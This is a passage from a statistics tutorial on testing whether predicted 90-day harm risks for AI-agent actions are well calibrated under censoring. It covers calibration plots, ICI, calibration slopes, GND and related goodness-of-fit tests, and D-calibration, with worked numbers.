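| Mean predicted risk | Observed risk | Standard error | 95% interval | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.8% | 0.6 points | 1.6% to 4.0% | 1.40 |
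| 5% | 6.3% | 0.92 points | 4.5% to 8.1% | 1.26 |
| 12% | 15.0% | 1.4 points | 12.3% to 17.7% | 1.25 |

All three points on the plot lie above the diagonal, each with a vertical line showing its interval. The lines for the 2% and 5% groups cross the diagonal, so either gap could easily be due to chance. The line for the 12% group ends just above the diagonal. The points rise from left to right, which is a sign of good discrimination, but the predicted risks are too low in all three groups.

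Across all 3,000 actions, the mean observed risk is (2.8 + 6.3 + 15.0)/3 = 8.03% and the mean predicted risk is 6.33%. The observed-to-expected ratio is therefore

8.03 / 6.33 = 1.27

To get its interval, we combine the standard errors of the three groups:

√(0.6² + 0.92² + 1.4²) / 3 = 0.59 points

The 95% interval is 6.9% to 9.2% for the mean observed risk and 1.08 to 1.45 for the ratio. The ratio's interval excludes 1, although two of the three groups are individually compatible with their predictions. Grouped significance tests such as Hosmer–Lemeshow combine the gaps between observed and predicted risk differently.

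The overall observed risk is the average of the group estimates. A single Kaplan–Meier curve for the pooled record can give a different answer if follow-up is longer for risky actions. Suppose a perfect predictor assigns a 90-day risk of 2% to 1,000 actions and 12% to another 1,000, with constant hazards. Operators watch all the riskier actions for 90 days but stop watching 80% of the safer ones at day 30. The true average risk is 7%, but the pooled curve gives about 9.2%, because most of the actions still watched after day 30 are the riskier ones. The perfect predictor would appear to underestimate risk, with an observed-to-predicted ratio of 1.32. Estimating risk within each group avoids this error. Pseudo-values and IPCW weights calculated from the pooled record are also subject to it, so evaluators should calculate them within groups too if the length of follow-up varies with predicted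 risk.

### Axes for low risks

Plotting software often draws both axes from 0 to 1. On a plot 10 cm wide, the three points would then fall in a corner measuring 1.2 by 1.5 cm. The point for the 2% group would be 0.8 mm above the diagonal, less than the width of a typical marker, even though the observed risk is 40% higher than predicted. The gaps for the 5% and 12% groups would be 1.3 mm and 3 mm. A reader could easily conclude that the predictor is well calibrated.

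If both axes end at 20% instead, the gaps grow to 4, 6.5 and 15 mm. This range works for the example but not for a predictor whose risks vary from 0.01% to 10%. Logarithmic axes are better for such a predictor because equal distances on them represent equal ratios. For example, a predictor that underestimates every risk by a fifth produces a line parallel to the diagonal. However, a group with no recorded harm has an observed risk of zero, which cannot appear on a logarithmic axis, so the plot should list such groups separately with the upper limits of their intervals.

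It's also useful to draw a histogram of the predicted risks under the plot, because much of the plot's range may contain only a few actions. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* cautions that readers may over-interpret a large departure from the diagonal in such a sparse region. Austin and colleagues therefore show the density of predictions and draw their curves only between the 1st and 99th percentiles of predicted risk.

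### Smooth curves

A smooth curve shows observed risk at every predicted value without dividing the actions into groups. Austin and colleagues fit a second model, whose only purpose is to relate the predictions to the outcomes. They first transform each predicted risk p with the complementary log–log function:

x = log(−log(1 − p))

The inner part, −log(1 − p), is the cumulative hazard over the 90 days, so x is its logarithm. A predicted risk of 5% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.0513 and x = −2.97. The transformation makes the fit simpler. If one action has twice the predicted hazard of another throughout the 90 days, their values of x differ by log 2, and the logarithms of their true hazards should also differ by log 2 if the predictions are right.

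The second model then estimates the hazard of harm from x and time:

log h(t) = g(x, t)

Here g is a flexible function estimated from the data, and the fit uses the censored records (Y, Δ) directly. The fitted hazard gives the risk by day 90 for each predicted value, and the plot shows this risk against p.

Austin and colleagues compare two versions of this model. Hazard regression lets the effect of x change over time. The other version is a Cox model, the most widely used regression model for survival data:

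h(t) = h₀(t) exp(s(x))

where h₀(t) is a baseline hazard common to all actions and s is a restricted cubic spline. Such a spline consists of cubic curves joined smoothly at points called knots, with straight lines at both ends. The Cox version is easier to run in standard software, but it assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio between the hazards at two values of x stays the same throughout the 90 days. This would fail if the risky actions did most of their harm in the first week while the safer ones did theirs evenly over three months.

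Both versions worked well when the predictions came from a correct model. The average curves stayed close to the diagonal with up to 60% of cases censored, but the simulation tested only the favorable case, in which censoring times are independent of event times. The individual curves varied a lot where predictions were sparse with 500 cases, but hardly varied with 10,000.

Austin and colleagues recommend three knots, based on 1,000 simulated samples in which three usually gave smaller errors than four or five. However, the true calibration curve in those samples was the diagonal, which favors the least flexible curve. When they simulated a miscalibrated model with a bent calibration curve, hazard regression generally came closer to the true curve than the three-knot spline.

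Smoothing pseudo-values is simpler to describe. Every action has a predicted risk and a pseudo-value for its outcome, so one can plot the pairs and fit any standard smoother to them. Booth and colleagues used a nearest-neighbor method, which estimates the observed risk at a predicted risk of 5% from the actions with predictions closest to 5%. They applied it to colon cancer survival models built from data on patients diagnosed from 1995 to 2004. When they plotted the results for patients diagnosed in 2005, they found that a standard model overestimated the 10-year risk of death because survival had improved.

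Evaluators can draw these curves with *pmcalibration*, a package for the statistical language R that handles both yes-or-no and right-censored outcomes, according to its RDocumentation page.

### Groups or curves

Frank Harrell, who co-developed the spline method, objects to groups because their boundaries are arbitrary and because replacing each prediction with a group average loses precision. Suppose half of the actions in the 5% group have a predicted risk of 3% and the other half 7%, while the true risk is 5% for all of them. The group's average prediction matches its observed risk, so its point lies on the diagonal. A boundary at 5% would have split the group into two points, one above the diagonal and one below it. A smooth curve would reveal the error without any boundary, because it would be nearly flat between 3% and 7%.

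The analyst also makes choices when smoothing, but they are harder to see. The type of model and the number of knots or neighbors both affect the result. Austin and colleagues compared a Cox model with a random survival forest, a machine learning method that averages many decision trees, on 7,608 patients hospitalized with heart failure. For deaths within one year, the forest had a slightly smaller average calibration error than the Cox model when they drew the curves with splines (2.9 against 3.0 percentage points), but a larger one when they used hazard regression (4.3 against 3.9).

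A reader can check a grouped plot by hand from the number of harms and actions in each group. It makes sense to draw the grouped points on top of a smooth curve. If the curve bends where no group departs from the diagonal, the bend may come from the smoother or from a handful of actions.

### ICI, E50 and E90

Several measures summarize the distance between a smooth calibration curve and the diagonal. For each action, take the absolute difference between its predicted risk Rᵢ and the height of the curve at that prediction, ĉ(Rᵢ). The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the mean of these differences:

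ICI = (1/n) Σ |ĉ(Rᵢ) − Rᵢ|

E50 is the median absolute difference between predicted and observed risk, and E90 is the 90th percentile of those differences. Some software also reports Emax, the largest difference, which depends heavily on the ends of the calibration curve, where data are sparse.

We can calculate rough values of the ICI, E50 and E90 by using the three group estimates as the curve. The differences are 0.8, 1.3 and 3.0 percentage points, so the ICI is 1.7 points, E50 is 1.3 and E90 is 3.0. The ICI does not show the direction of the errors. A predictor that overestimated risk by 1.7 points for every action would have the same ICI, but its observed-to-expected ratio would be below 1.

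Chance alone also makes the ICI positive, because absolute differences cannot cancel. With the standard errors in the example, a perfectly calibrated predictor would have an ICI of about 0.8 points on average. Austin and colleagues found the same effect when they simulated a model that lacked an interaction between two features but was still close to calibrated. Its true ICI at the median event time was 0.8 points. The average spline estimate was 1.8 points with 500 cases, 1.4 with 1,000 and 1.1 with 10,000, so a predictor can look worse just because evaluators tested it on fewer cases.

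Analysts often use the bootstrap to put an interval around the ICI. They draw new samples of the same size from the record, with replacement, and recalculate the ICI for each one. *ACCEPT 2·0*, a study of a tool that predicts flare-ups of a chronic lung disease, used this method for single models and for differences between models. The bootstrap does not remove the upward bias, since every new sample adds noise. When AI actions share an incident or a training run, evaluators should resample whole clusters of linked actions, or the interval will be too narrow.

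Austin and colleagues note that there is no accepted threshold for a good ICI, and they see its main use in comparing models on the same data. In their heart failure study, the five-year ICI was 6.5 points for the Cox model and 7.7 for the forest. By contrast, *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an ICI of 0.5 points as degraded calibration and one of 0.1 points as resolving the problem. Its models predict heart disease and stroke for 4 million people in Britain.

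The ICI is easier to interpret alongside the average risk. If every action has a true risk of 0.5%, a predictor that assigns all of them a risk of zero has an ICI of 0.5 percentage points. By ICI alone, it would look far better than either heart failure model, even though it misses all of the risk.

### Intercept and slope

The logistic regression that gives the calibration intercept and slope for yes-or-no outcomes needs a known outcome for every action, so with censored records it requires IPCW weights. An alternative is to fit a straight line on the complementary log–log scale:

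log(−log(1 − c(R))) = a + b log(−log(1 − R))

where c(R) is the observed risk among actions with predicted risk R. Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. Analysts usually estimate the slope b from the full equation, and then estimate the intercept a again with the slope fixed at 1, so that a measures only the overall level.

For the three groups, the observed values on this scale are higher than the predicted ones by 0.34, 0.24 and 0.24. Weighting each group by its precision gives a slope of 0.96 (95% interval 0.73 to 1.19). With the slope fixed at 1, the intercept is 0.25 (interval 0.10 to 0.41). The predictor therefore seems to have about the right spread, but the hazard is higher than predicted by a factor of e^0.25, or about 1.3.

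Rahman, Ambler and colleagues (2017), in *Review and evaluation of performance measures for survival prediction models*, estimate the slope with a Cox model instead. If the predictor is itself a Cox model, its survival curve has the form

S(t | x) = S₀(t)^exp(η)

where S₀ is a baseline survival curve and η, the prognostic index, combines the features into one number. Taking the complementary log–log of the predicted risk gives η plus a constant, so η can replace it in the regression. The slope is then the coefficient of η in a new Cox model, which the analyst fits to the test data. Rahman and colleagues recommend reporting it routinely, and note that a slope far below 1 suggests overfitting, meaning that the model learned chance patterns in its training data.

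This Cox slope doesn't measure the overall level of risk, because the new model estimates its own baseline hazard. If the true hazard were ten times the predicted hazard for every action, the slope would still be 1. A report should therefore give the slope together with an intercept or an observed-to-expected ratio.

### An error measure with a confidence interval

Yadlowsky, Basu and Tian (2019), in *A Calibration Metric for Risk Scores with Survival Data*, propose a measure that does not depend on groups and comes with a confidence interval. They object to tests that report only a p-value, because it mixes the size of the error with the size of the sample. Their measure is the weighted mean squared calibration error:

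θ = E[w(R) (R − c(R))²]

where c(R) is again the true risk among actions with predicted risk R, and w is a weight that the evaluator chooses.

With w = 1, a predicted risk of 1% counts the same as one of 50% if the true risks are 5% and 54%, since both are off by 4 points. But in the first case the true risk is five times the prediction. To measure relative error, Yadlowsky and colleagues use

w(R) = 1 / min(R², (1 − R)²)

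For risks below 50%, this divides each error by the predicted risk before squaring it, so the square root of θ is roughly a typical relative error. The relative errors for the three groups are 40%, 26% and 25%, and their root mean square is 31%.

Part of that 31% is noise in the observed risks. Dividing the standard errors by the predicted risks gives 30%, 18% and 12%, whose squares average 0.046. The squared gaps average 0.097. Subtracting 0.046 from this leaves 0.051, and its square root gives a relative error of 23%.

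Yadlowsky and colleagues avoid this inflation in another way, with the estimator

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ w(Rᵢ) (Dᵢ/Gᵢ) (Rᵢ − 1{Tᵢ ≤ 90}) (Rᵢ − ĉ(Rᵢ))

Dᵢ equals 1 if the 90-day outcome of action i is known, and 1/Gᵢ is its IPCW weight. The formula multiplies the estimated gap by the difference between the prediction and the raw outcome, which is 0 or 1, instead of squaring the gap. The curve ĉ comes from a Kaplan–Meier estimate that gives more weight to actions with similar predicted risks. The data are divided into parts, and the curve for each part is estimated from the others, so that an action's own outcome does not affect the height of its curve. The noise then tends to cancel across actions, and the estimate can be negative when the true error is near zero.

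The censoring weights can vary with predicted risk, so the method allows for riskier actions having longer or shorter follow-up. But it requires that some actions at every level of predicted risk stay under observation until day 90. In simulations with 500 to 4,000 cases, the 95% intervals contained the true error in 92% to 99% of the samples.

The relative weights become very large for predictions near zero, so Yadlowsky and colleagues suggest ignoring predictions below a threshold such as 1%. They argue that it rarely matters in medicine whether a patient's risk is 0.1% or 0.01%. The argument is weaker for AI agents that act at scale, because over a million actions that is the difference between about 1,000 harms and 100. Evaluators of such agents would need a lower threshold and many more actions to test calibration down to it.

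Yadlowsky and colleagues applied the measure to American equations for the 10-year risk of heart attack and stroke, whose calibration was in dispute. They compared the 2013 equations with a revised version that two of the researchers had helped develop, and with the older Framingham score. They used a threshold of 2.5%.

| Equations | Estimate of θ | 95% interval | Relative error at the upper limit |
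|---|---|---|---|
| Revised version | 0.006 | −0.034 to 0.047 | 22% |
| 2013 version | 0.026 | −0.027 to 0.079 | 28% |
| Framingham score | 0.163 | 0.083 to 0.244 | 49% |

The interval for the Framingham score excludes zero, so the method detected a large error. It could not show which of the other two was better calibrated, since their intervals overlap almost entirely and both include zero. Results for subgroups were even less certain. Among Black women, the interval for the revised equations ran from −0.113 to 0.164, which is consistent with both perfect calibration and a typical relative error of 40%.

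## Hosmer–Lemeshow-style tests for censored data

In the plot with three groups, two were compatible with their predictions and the third narrowly was not. A grouped significance test combines the gaps between predicted and observed risk in all the groups into one number and converts it to a p-value, the probability of a number at least as large if the predictions are right.

### The original test and the term that censoring breaks

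Hosmer and Lemeshow proposed the best-known test of this kind in 1980, for logistic regression models whose outcomes are all known. Evaluators divide the actions into groups by predicted risk and calculate

HL = Σ (O − np)² / (np(1 − p))

where the sum runs over the groups. In each group, n is the number of actions, p is their mean predicted risk, and O is the number that caused harm by day 90. The numerator is the squared gap between the observed and expected number of harms. The denominator is the variance of the number of harms if every action in the group has probability p of causing one.

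If the predictions are right and the groups are not too small, each term is distributed approximately like the square of a standard normal variable, which averages 1. A sum of K independent such squares has a chi-square distribution with K degrees of freedom, so a sum far out in the upper tail is evidence against the predictions.

Censoring leaves O, the number of harmful outcomes in a group, unknown. For the 1,000 actions with a predicted risk of 5%, counting the 464 unknown outcomes as harmless gives a term of (48 − 50)²/47.5 = 0.08, while dropping them gives 17.7.

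In her master's thesis, *Hosmer-Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test* (University of Washington, 2012), Guffey simulated counting censored cases as event-free. She fitted a logistic regression to the resulting outcomes and applied the original Hosmer–Lemeshow test. With 30% censoring, a constant baseline hazard and ten groups, the test rejected the model in 68% of samples of 500 and in every sample of 5,000.

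### Nam–D'Agostino: the Kaplan–Meier risk with a binomial variance

Nam and D'Agostino replaced the observed share of harms, O/n, with the Kaplan–Meier risk at the horizon, KM:

ND = Σ (KM − p)² / (p(1 − p)/n)

Without censoring, the Kaplan–Meier risk equals O/n and the formula reduces to the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic. With censoring, the numerator remains valid as long as censoring is independent within each group, but the denominator is too small because it is still the variance for n fully observed outcomes.

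According to Guffey, the formula for this test that D'Agostino and Nam printed in 2004 omits the factor n, the group size, although their software includes it. Code that follows the printed formula would make the statistic a thousand times too small in groups of 1,000, and hardly any predictor would fail.

### Greenwood–Nam–D'Agostino: the variance of the estimate itself

Demler, Paynter and Cook repaired the denominator in 2015 by using the Greenwood variance of each Kaplan–Meier estimate:

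GND = Σ (KM − p)² / Var(KM)

The Greenwood–Nam–D'Agostino (GND) test does not require a model of how risk depends on features or assume proportional hazards, so it works for any predictor that gives a risk at day 90.

For the three groups of 1,000 actions, the two tests give the following results. Gaps and standard errors are in percentage points.

| Mean predicted risk | Gap | Binomial standard error | Nam–D'Agostino term | Greenwood standard error | GND term |
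|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.80 | 0.44 | 3.3 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 1.31 | 0.69 | 3.6 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| 12% | 3.00 | 1.03 | 8.5 | 1.40 | 4.6 |
| Sum | | | 15.4 | | 8.4 |

The p-value on three degrees of freedom is 0.0015 for Nam–D'Agostino and 0.038 for GND. Both tests reject the predictions at the 5% level, but the Nam–D'Agostino p-value is about 25 times smaller, which makes the evidence against the predictions look stronger.

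The gaps are identical, so the statistics differ only because of the variance. In the 5% group, the binomial formula uses the predicted risk and gives a standard error of 0.69 points. Using the observed risk of 6.3% would give 0.77 points with full follow-up, and censoring raises this to 0.92. Across all three groups, switching from predicted to observed risk lowers the statistic from 15.4 to 12.3, and allowing for censoring lowers it further to 8.4.

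The Nam–D'Agostino test is unreliable because of censoring. In this record, censoring makes the variances about 1.4 times as large as they would be with full follow-up. A statistic that left out this increase would reject exactly correct predictions in about 14% of records instead of the intended 5%.

The other part is a weakness of GND. The test is somewhat more likely to reject a predictor that overestimates harm than one that underestimates it by the same amount, whereas a safety check should do the opposite. Suppose 1,000 fully observed actions have a predicted risk of 5%. If 3.7% of them cause harm, the GND term is 4.7. If 6.3% cause harm, the term is only 2.9, even though the gap is the same size, because a higher observed risk comes with a larger estimated variance.

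### Degrees of freedom

Published tests use different degrees of freedom for K groups. Hosmer and Lemeshow used K − 2. Nam and D'Agostino used K − 1, as did Demler and colleagues in their 2018 paper. *Clustering of Largely Right-Censored Oropharyngeal Head and Neck Cancer Patients* applied the Nam–D'Agostino test to ten groups with 8 degrees of freedom, which is K − 2.

These researchers subtracted degrees of freedom because they usually tested a model on the data they had used to fit it. Fitting pulls the predictions toward the outcomes, so the gaps are smaller than they would be on new data. That does not happen if evaluators saved every prediction before the action ran. Each group then contributes a full independent square, and the right number of degrees of freedom is K. *Assessing the goodness of fit of personal risk models* (Gong, Quante and colleagues, 2014) considers models specified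 in advance and uses K for this reason.

For saved predictions, subtracting degrees of freedom makes the test reject correct predictions too often. With three groups, the 5% cut-off for two degrees of freedom is 5.99, and a correct predictor's test statistic would exceed it 11% of the time. With ten groups, the false rejection rate is 7.6% with K − 1 degrees of freedom and 11% with K − 2. In the example, using two degrees of freedom would lower the GND p-value from 0.038 to 0.015.

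Published p-values are worth recalculating, since even specialists sometimes get them wrong. Gong and colleagues report a statistic of 1.22 and a p-value of 0.27 for a breast cancer model tested in four groups. That p-value corresponds to one degree of freedom, whereas four degrees of freedom would give 0.87.

Using K also requires the groups to be independent. If a single incident involves actions in several risk groups, the observed risks of those groups rise together, and none of these choices gives a valid p-value.

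### Grønnesby–Borgan: observed minus expected harms in a Cox model

Grønnesby and Borgan avoid the Kaplan–Meier estimate altogether. They compare the number of recorded harms with the number that a Cox model implies for the time during which each action was under observation. The difference for one action is its martingale residual:

Mᵢ = Δᵢ − Λ̂₀(Yᵢ) exp(ηᵢ)

Here Δᵢ is the harm indicator, Yᵢ is the length of follow-up, ηᵢ is the model's prognostic index, and Λ̂₀(Yᵢ) is the cumulative baseline hazard up to the end of follow-up. If the model gives an action 0.03 expected harms by day 35, the residual is −0.03 if the action's logs stopped that day without any harm, and 0.97 if it caused harm that day.

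The analyst sums the residuals within each risk group. If the model is right, each sum should be near zero. The test combines these sums, accounting for the correlations between them. The analyst estimates the baseline hazard from the same data, which forces the residuals to sum to zero overall. One group is therefore redundant, and a test with K groups has K − 1 degrees of freedom. *Testing Calibration of Cox Survival Models at Extremes of Event Risk* (Soave and Strug, 2018) describes May and Hosmer's shortcut, which is to fit the Cox model, add indicators for all but one group, and use the standard score test of whether they improve the fit.

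The test assumes proportional hazards. A more serious limitation for checking saved predictions is that, like the Cox slope, it misses any error in the overall level of risk. In the three groups, the observed cumulative hazards are 1.40, 1.27 and 1.27 times the predicted ones, so the predictor underestimates harm in every group. A new baseline would absorb a common factor of about 1.3, leaving almost nothing to detect. A test of whether the three factors differ gives a statistic of about 0.2 on two degrees of freedom (p = 0.91). A Grønnesby–Borgan test would behave similarly, and the predictor would pass.

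Gong and colleagues keep the comparison of counts but take the expected number from the predicted curves as they stand:

T = Σ (O − E)² / E, with E = Σ −log S(Yᵢ | xᵢ)

In this formula, O is the number of recorded harms in a group, and E is the sum of the predicted cumulative hazards of the group's actions, each taken up to the end of that action's follow-up. Nothing is re-estimated, so T has K degrees of freedom and can detect an error in the overall level. The group with a predicted risk of 5% has 48 recorded harms against 38.6 expected if its hazards are constant, so it contributes 2.3 to T, close to its GND term of 2.0. Because E uses each action's own predicted hazard and follow-up, the test allows follow-up to depend on predicted risk even within a group. However, T requires the whole predicted curve and also responds to errors in timing before day 90.

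### How often each test rejects a correct model

A test's Type I error rate is how often it rejects correct predictions. This rate should be 5% when evaluators use a 5% level. The theory behind these tests holds only in large samples, so statisticians check the rate by simulation.

Guffey generated 5,000 data sets for each setting. The settings had 100 to 5,000 cases and a constant, rising or humped baseline hazard. She fitted a Cox model of the correct form to each data set and tested it on the same data. The rejection rates below are for 1,000 cases, ten groups, a strong predictor and a constant baseline hazard.

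| Censoring | Nam–D'Agostino | Grønnesby–Borgan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 30.8% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 87.7% | 6.8% |

The Grønnesby–Borgan test rejects near the intended 5% of correct models, while Nam–D'Agostino rejects far too many at high censoring. Larger samples made this worse, and with 5,000 cases and 50% censoring it rejected 46% of correct models. However, the horizon was the longest time in each data set, when very few cases were still under observation. When Guffey moved it to half that time, the rejection rate at 50% censoring was about 6% for the constant hazard and about 10% for the other two hazards. The share of censored cases is therefore a poor guide by itself to the test's reliability, which depends on how many actions are still being followed as day 90 approaches.

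The low rate at 10% censoring has a different cause. The binomial formula assumes that all actions in a group have the same risk, which overstates the variance when their risks differ. If half of a group has a risk of 20% and the other half 90%, the true variance per action is 0.125, but the formula gives 0.248. Guffey's strong predictor produced widely varying risks. With a much weaker predictor, the rate at 10% censoring was close to 5%, which fits this explanation. Testing the models on their own training data probably lowered the rate too.

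Demler and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in 2018. They applied the Nam–D'Agostino formula to a reclassification table, which groups cases by their risk category under each of two models. The test had the correct error rate without censoring, but became too conservative as censoring increased, rejecting correct models less often than intended.

They do not explain this, and the size of the Kaplan–Meier variance alone would have pushed the rate up. Other features of their setting could have pushed it down. They fitted the models to the data they tested, the categories were wide, and some cells contained very few events, which censoring reduced further. It is also unclear which version they simulated, because the text describes the one with Kaplan–Meier risks and the figure caption refers to the one with raw event counts. Most of these complications disappear when saved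 predictions are tested in a few large groups with similar risks, and the test is then more likely to reject too often than too rarely.

Censoring affected the reclassification test much less when it used the Greenwood variance. Demler and colleagues used samples of 1,000 to 10,000, an event rate of 10%, rising and falling baseline hazards, and censoring rates of 0%, 25% and 50%, with 1,000 repetitions each. The Type I error rate was generally no higher than 5% and sometimes well below it.

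These results come from models tested on their own training data. Gong and colleagues simulated predictions fixed in advance, the case relevant here, using K degrees of freedom and variances that account for censoring. Their 1,000 cases had an average 10-year risk of about 4%, and more than 40% of follow-up would have ended early. With a single group, the test rejected correct predictions 4.9% of the time. With five groups formed by predicted risk, it rejected them 8.7% of the time, and 7.1% with 10,000 cases. The version that compares recorded with expected counts had error rates of 5.2% and 4.4%.

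### At least five harms per group

The excess rejections in five groups are expected with such small counts. With 1,000 cases, a risk of 4% and that much censoring, only about 30 events are recorded, and few of them fall in the lowest-risk groups.

The GND statistic can be unreliable when a group has few harms. Suppose a group has 100 fully observed actions, a predicted risk of 3% and one harm. If the prediction were correct, one harm or none would occur 19% of the time. But the Greenwood standard error for an observed risk of 1% is only 1.0 percentage point, so the 2-point gap adds 4.0 to the GND statistic, which is enough on its own to reject the prediction at the 5% level. With no harms, the Greenwood variance is zero and the statistic is undefined.

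Demler and colleagues therefore merge any cell with fewer than five events into a neighboring one and reduce the degrees of freedom accordingly. They note that this biases the test somewhat toward the reference model. The R function *scalib_gnd* merges automatically, starting with ten groups and combining those with fewer than five events. Its manual version gives a warning if a group has fewer than five events and stops if one has fewer than two.

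Merging groups based on recorded harms lets the outcomes shape the groups. Merging a group with surprisingly few harms into another may hide evidence that the predictor overestimated the first group's risk. Soave and Strug instead apply the rule of five to expected events. For saved predictions, this means adding up the predicted hazard over each action's follow-up. The length of follow-up depends on outcomes only for actions whose follow-up ended with a harm, and evaluators can remove that dependence by using the planned length instead.

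Five events per group is a minimum, and more is better. For the Grønnesby–Borgan test, Guffey cites simulations by May and Hosmer that suggest one group per 40 events, with at least two groups and at most ten. If the other two groups in the example lost the same share of harms to censoring as the 5% group, the record contains about 180 harms, enough for four groups under this rule. May and Hosmer did not derive the rule for GND, but it suggests the customary ten groups are often too many.

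### The p-value depends on the number of groups

Even when every group is large enough, whether the test rejects calibration can depend on the number of groups. The table shows the results for the 3,000 actions under three groupings.

| Groups | Statistic | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average of the three estimates) | 8.3 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 3 | 0.038 |
| 9 (each group split into three) | about 14 | 9 | about 0.11 |

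The first row compares the mean observed risk of 8.0% with the mean predicted risk of 6.3%. The last row assumes that the predictor makes the same error throughout each original group and that the smaller groups differ only by chance. Splitting the groups then adds six degrees of freedom, which raises the statistic by about 6 but adds no evidence of miscalibration. The statistic's actual value would vary from record to record.

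More groups are not always worse, since a single comparison misses errors that cancel in the overall average. But every additional group adds noise, and the test pays for the ability to detect irregular patterns with less power against a simple one. *Risk Models for Breast Cancer and Their Validation* makes this criticism of grouped tests and adds that they do not show where the errors lie. It suggests a Poisson regression of recorded events on expected ones,

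mean of Oᵢ = θ Eᵢ^γ

where calibration means θ = 1 and γ = 1. This takes two degrees of freedom however many actions there are. Here log θ and γ correspond to the calibration intercept and slope.

In simulations by Gong and colleagues, splitting cases into groups made the tests less likely to detect miscalibration. The model predicted roughly half the true event rate because it left out an important feature. With 1,000 cases, the Kaplan–Meier-style test detected the error 97% of the time with a single group but only 68% of the time with five groups. The detection rate of the test based on expected counts fell only from 99% to 96%.

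Evaluators should fix the number of groups in advance, as they do the boundaries.

### Weak power against omitted predictors

Gong's model was easy to reject because leaving out the feature changed the overall level of risk it predicted. If developers omit a feature and then refit the model, the overall level adjusts, and a grouped test has almost no chance of detecting the omission. In simulations by Demler and colleagues, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test on tenths of predicted risk detected a strong omitted predictor about 5% of the time, no more than its false-alarm rate, and larger samples did not improve detection.

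The test is working correctly in such cases, because the refitted predictions can be moderately calibrated and the test examines only moderate calibration. In the earlier example, half of the actions with a predicted risk of 5% have a true risk of 1% and half have a true risk of 9%. For 1,000 of these actions with full follow-up, the Hosmer–Lemeshow term would be close to zero. If evaluators could split the group by the missing feature, they would find about 5 harms in one half and 45 in the other, against 25 expected in each, and the statistic would be about 34 on two degrees of freedom.

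The reclassification test uses a second model to define the groups. Demler and colleagues place each case in a cell according to its risk category with and without a given feature, then apply the Greenwood–Nam–D'Agostino (GND) test to the cells. The test reached 80% power when each unit of the omitted feature multiplied the hazard by at least 1.7 to 2.2. At an event rate of 10%, this power required at least 5,000 cases.

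They also applied the test to data from the Women's Health Study. A cardiovascular model without current smoking had a test statistic of 24.8 (p < 0.001), while the model with smoking had 7.4 (p = 0.39) in the same cells. Total cholesterol was a highly significant predictor too, but the model without it passed (p = 0.28) because adding cholesterol moved few women into a different risk category.

Evaluators of an AI system can do something similar without a second model by grouping actions by a feature recorded at time zero, such as whether the agent had internet access, and running GND on those groups. They should name the feature in advance, because testing dozens of features will produce a few significant results by chance.

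### The highest-risk actions

A filter that blocks dangerous actions depends mostly on predictions near the top of the range. A test over ten groups can miss an error there because it combines the gaps from all ten, and a large gap in one group can easily be masked by small gaps in the other nine.

Soave and Strug designed an extreme-risk test that divides cases into 11 groups by predicted risk and adds up the martingale residuals in each, as in the Grønnesby–Borgan test. They standardize the sums and average their squares over the lowest and highest groups, then over the two lowest and two highest, and so on inward. The test statistic is the largest of these averages. Choosing the largest would normally inflate the error rate, so they simulate the statistic many times under a correct model, taking the largest average each time, and use those values to calculate the p-value.

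The test's Type I error rate was between 4.5% and 5.6% in the main simulations of 1,500 and 5,000 cases. It usually had more power than the Grønnesby–Borgan test when a model omitted an interaction between features, which distorts the highest and lowest risks most. The Grønnesby–Borgan test had slightly more power for some of the largest interactions, which caused errors across more of the risk range.

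In a study of 1,330 patients with cystic fibrosis, 203 of whom had developed diabetes, the extreme-risk test gave a p-value of 0.047 and the Grønnesby–Borgan test gave 0.21. The model overestimated risk in the highest-risk group. A p-value of 0.047 is weak evidence, especially when the test uses the same data used to build the model, but the plot of observed against expected events also suggested miscalibration.

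The extreme-risk test also re-estimates the baseline hazard, and Soave and Strug warn that on new data neither test can detect predictions that are systematically too high or too low. The extreme-risk test also gives the lowest risks as much weight as the highest, and the lowest may not interest someone running a filter. For saved predictions, it is simpler to choose the highest-risk group as the main target before seeing the outcomes and test only that group. In the example, the gap for the 12% group is 2.1 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.032 on one degree of freedom.

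### Choosing among the tests

For predictions saved in advance and checked at day 90, GND with K degrees of freedom is a reasonable default. It needs a few groups with boundaries fixed beforehand and at least five expected harms in each, preferably many more. Evaluators who mainly suspect that the predictor is too optimistic or too pessimistic overall should use a single comparison of mean observed and mean predicted risk as their primary test, because it has more power to detect that error. They should choose the primary test before the analysis, since running both tests and reporting the smaller p-value raises the false-alarm rate.

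When harms are rare and the whole predicted curve is available, comparing recorded with expected counts is the better choice. This test kept its error rate in the simulations where the Kaplan–Meier version did not, and its variance does not shrink when a group happens to have few harms. But if it rejects a predictor, the evaluators still need to find out whether the predicted risk at day 90 is wrong or only the predicted timing of harms.

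The Nam–D'Agostino test is suitable only if hardly any follow-up ends before day 90, and then it gives nearly the same answer as Hosmer–Lemeshow. The Grønnesby–Borgan and extreme-risk tests are for developers checking whether a Cox model has the right form for the data they fitted it to. If actions share incidents or training runs, all of these tests' formulas underestimate the variance, and evaluators should estimate it by resampling whole clusters, as for the ICI.

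## Testing the whole predicted curve with D-calibration and A-calibration

Grouped tests such as GND check the predicted risk at one date. A predictor can be right about the risk at day 90 and still predict harms in the wrong weeks. Evaluators could run separate tests at days 30, 60 and 90, but every extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. D-calibration and A-calibration each test the whole predicted curve at once. Both convert each harm time to a common scale on which harms should be spread evenly if the predictions are right.

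### Transformed harm times

The transformed harm time of an action is the value of its own predicted survival curve at the moment it caused harm:

U = S(T | x)

If an action with a constant hazard and a predicted 90-day risk of 5% causes harm on day 30, its transformed harm time is 0.983. If the predicted 90-day risk is 12% instead, the transformed time is 0.958, because the predicted risk of harm by day 30 is higher.

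Haider and colleagues illustrate the conversion with four cancer patients who died after 43.4, 31.1, 7.5 and 48.3 months. These times are hard to compare because the patients had very different prognoses. The converted times were 0.85, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.13, one in each quarter of the scale, as a correct model would produce on average.

To see why the values should be uniform, pick any number u between 0 and 1, and let t_u be the time at which the predicted curve has fallen to u. The curve never rises, so U is at most u exactly when harm comes at t_u or later. If the predicted curve is also the true one, then

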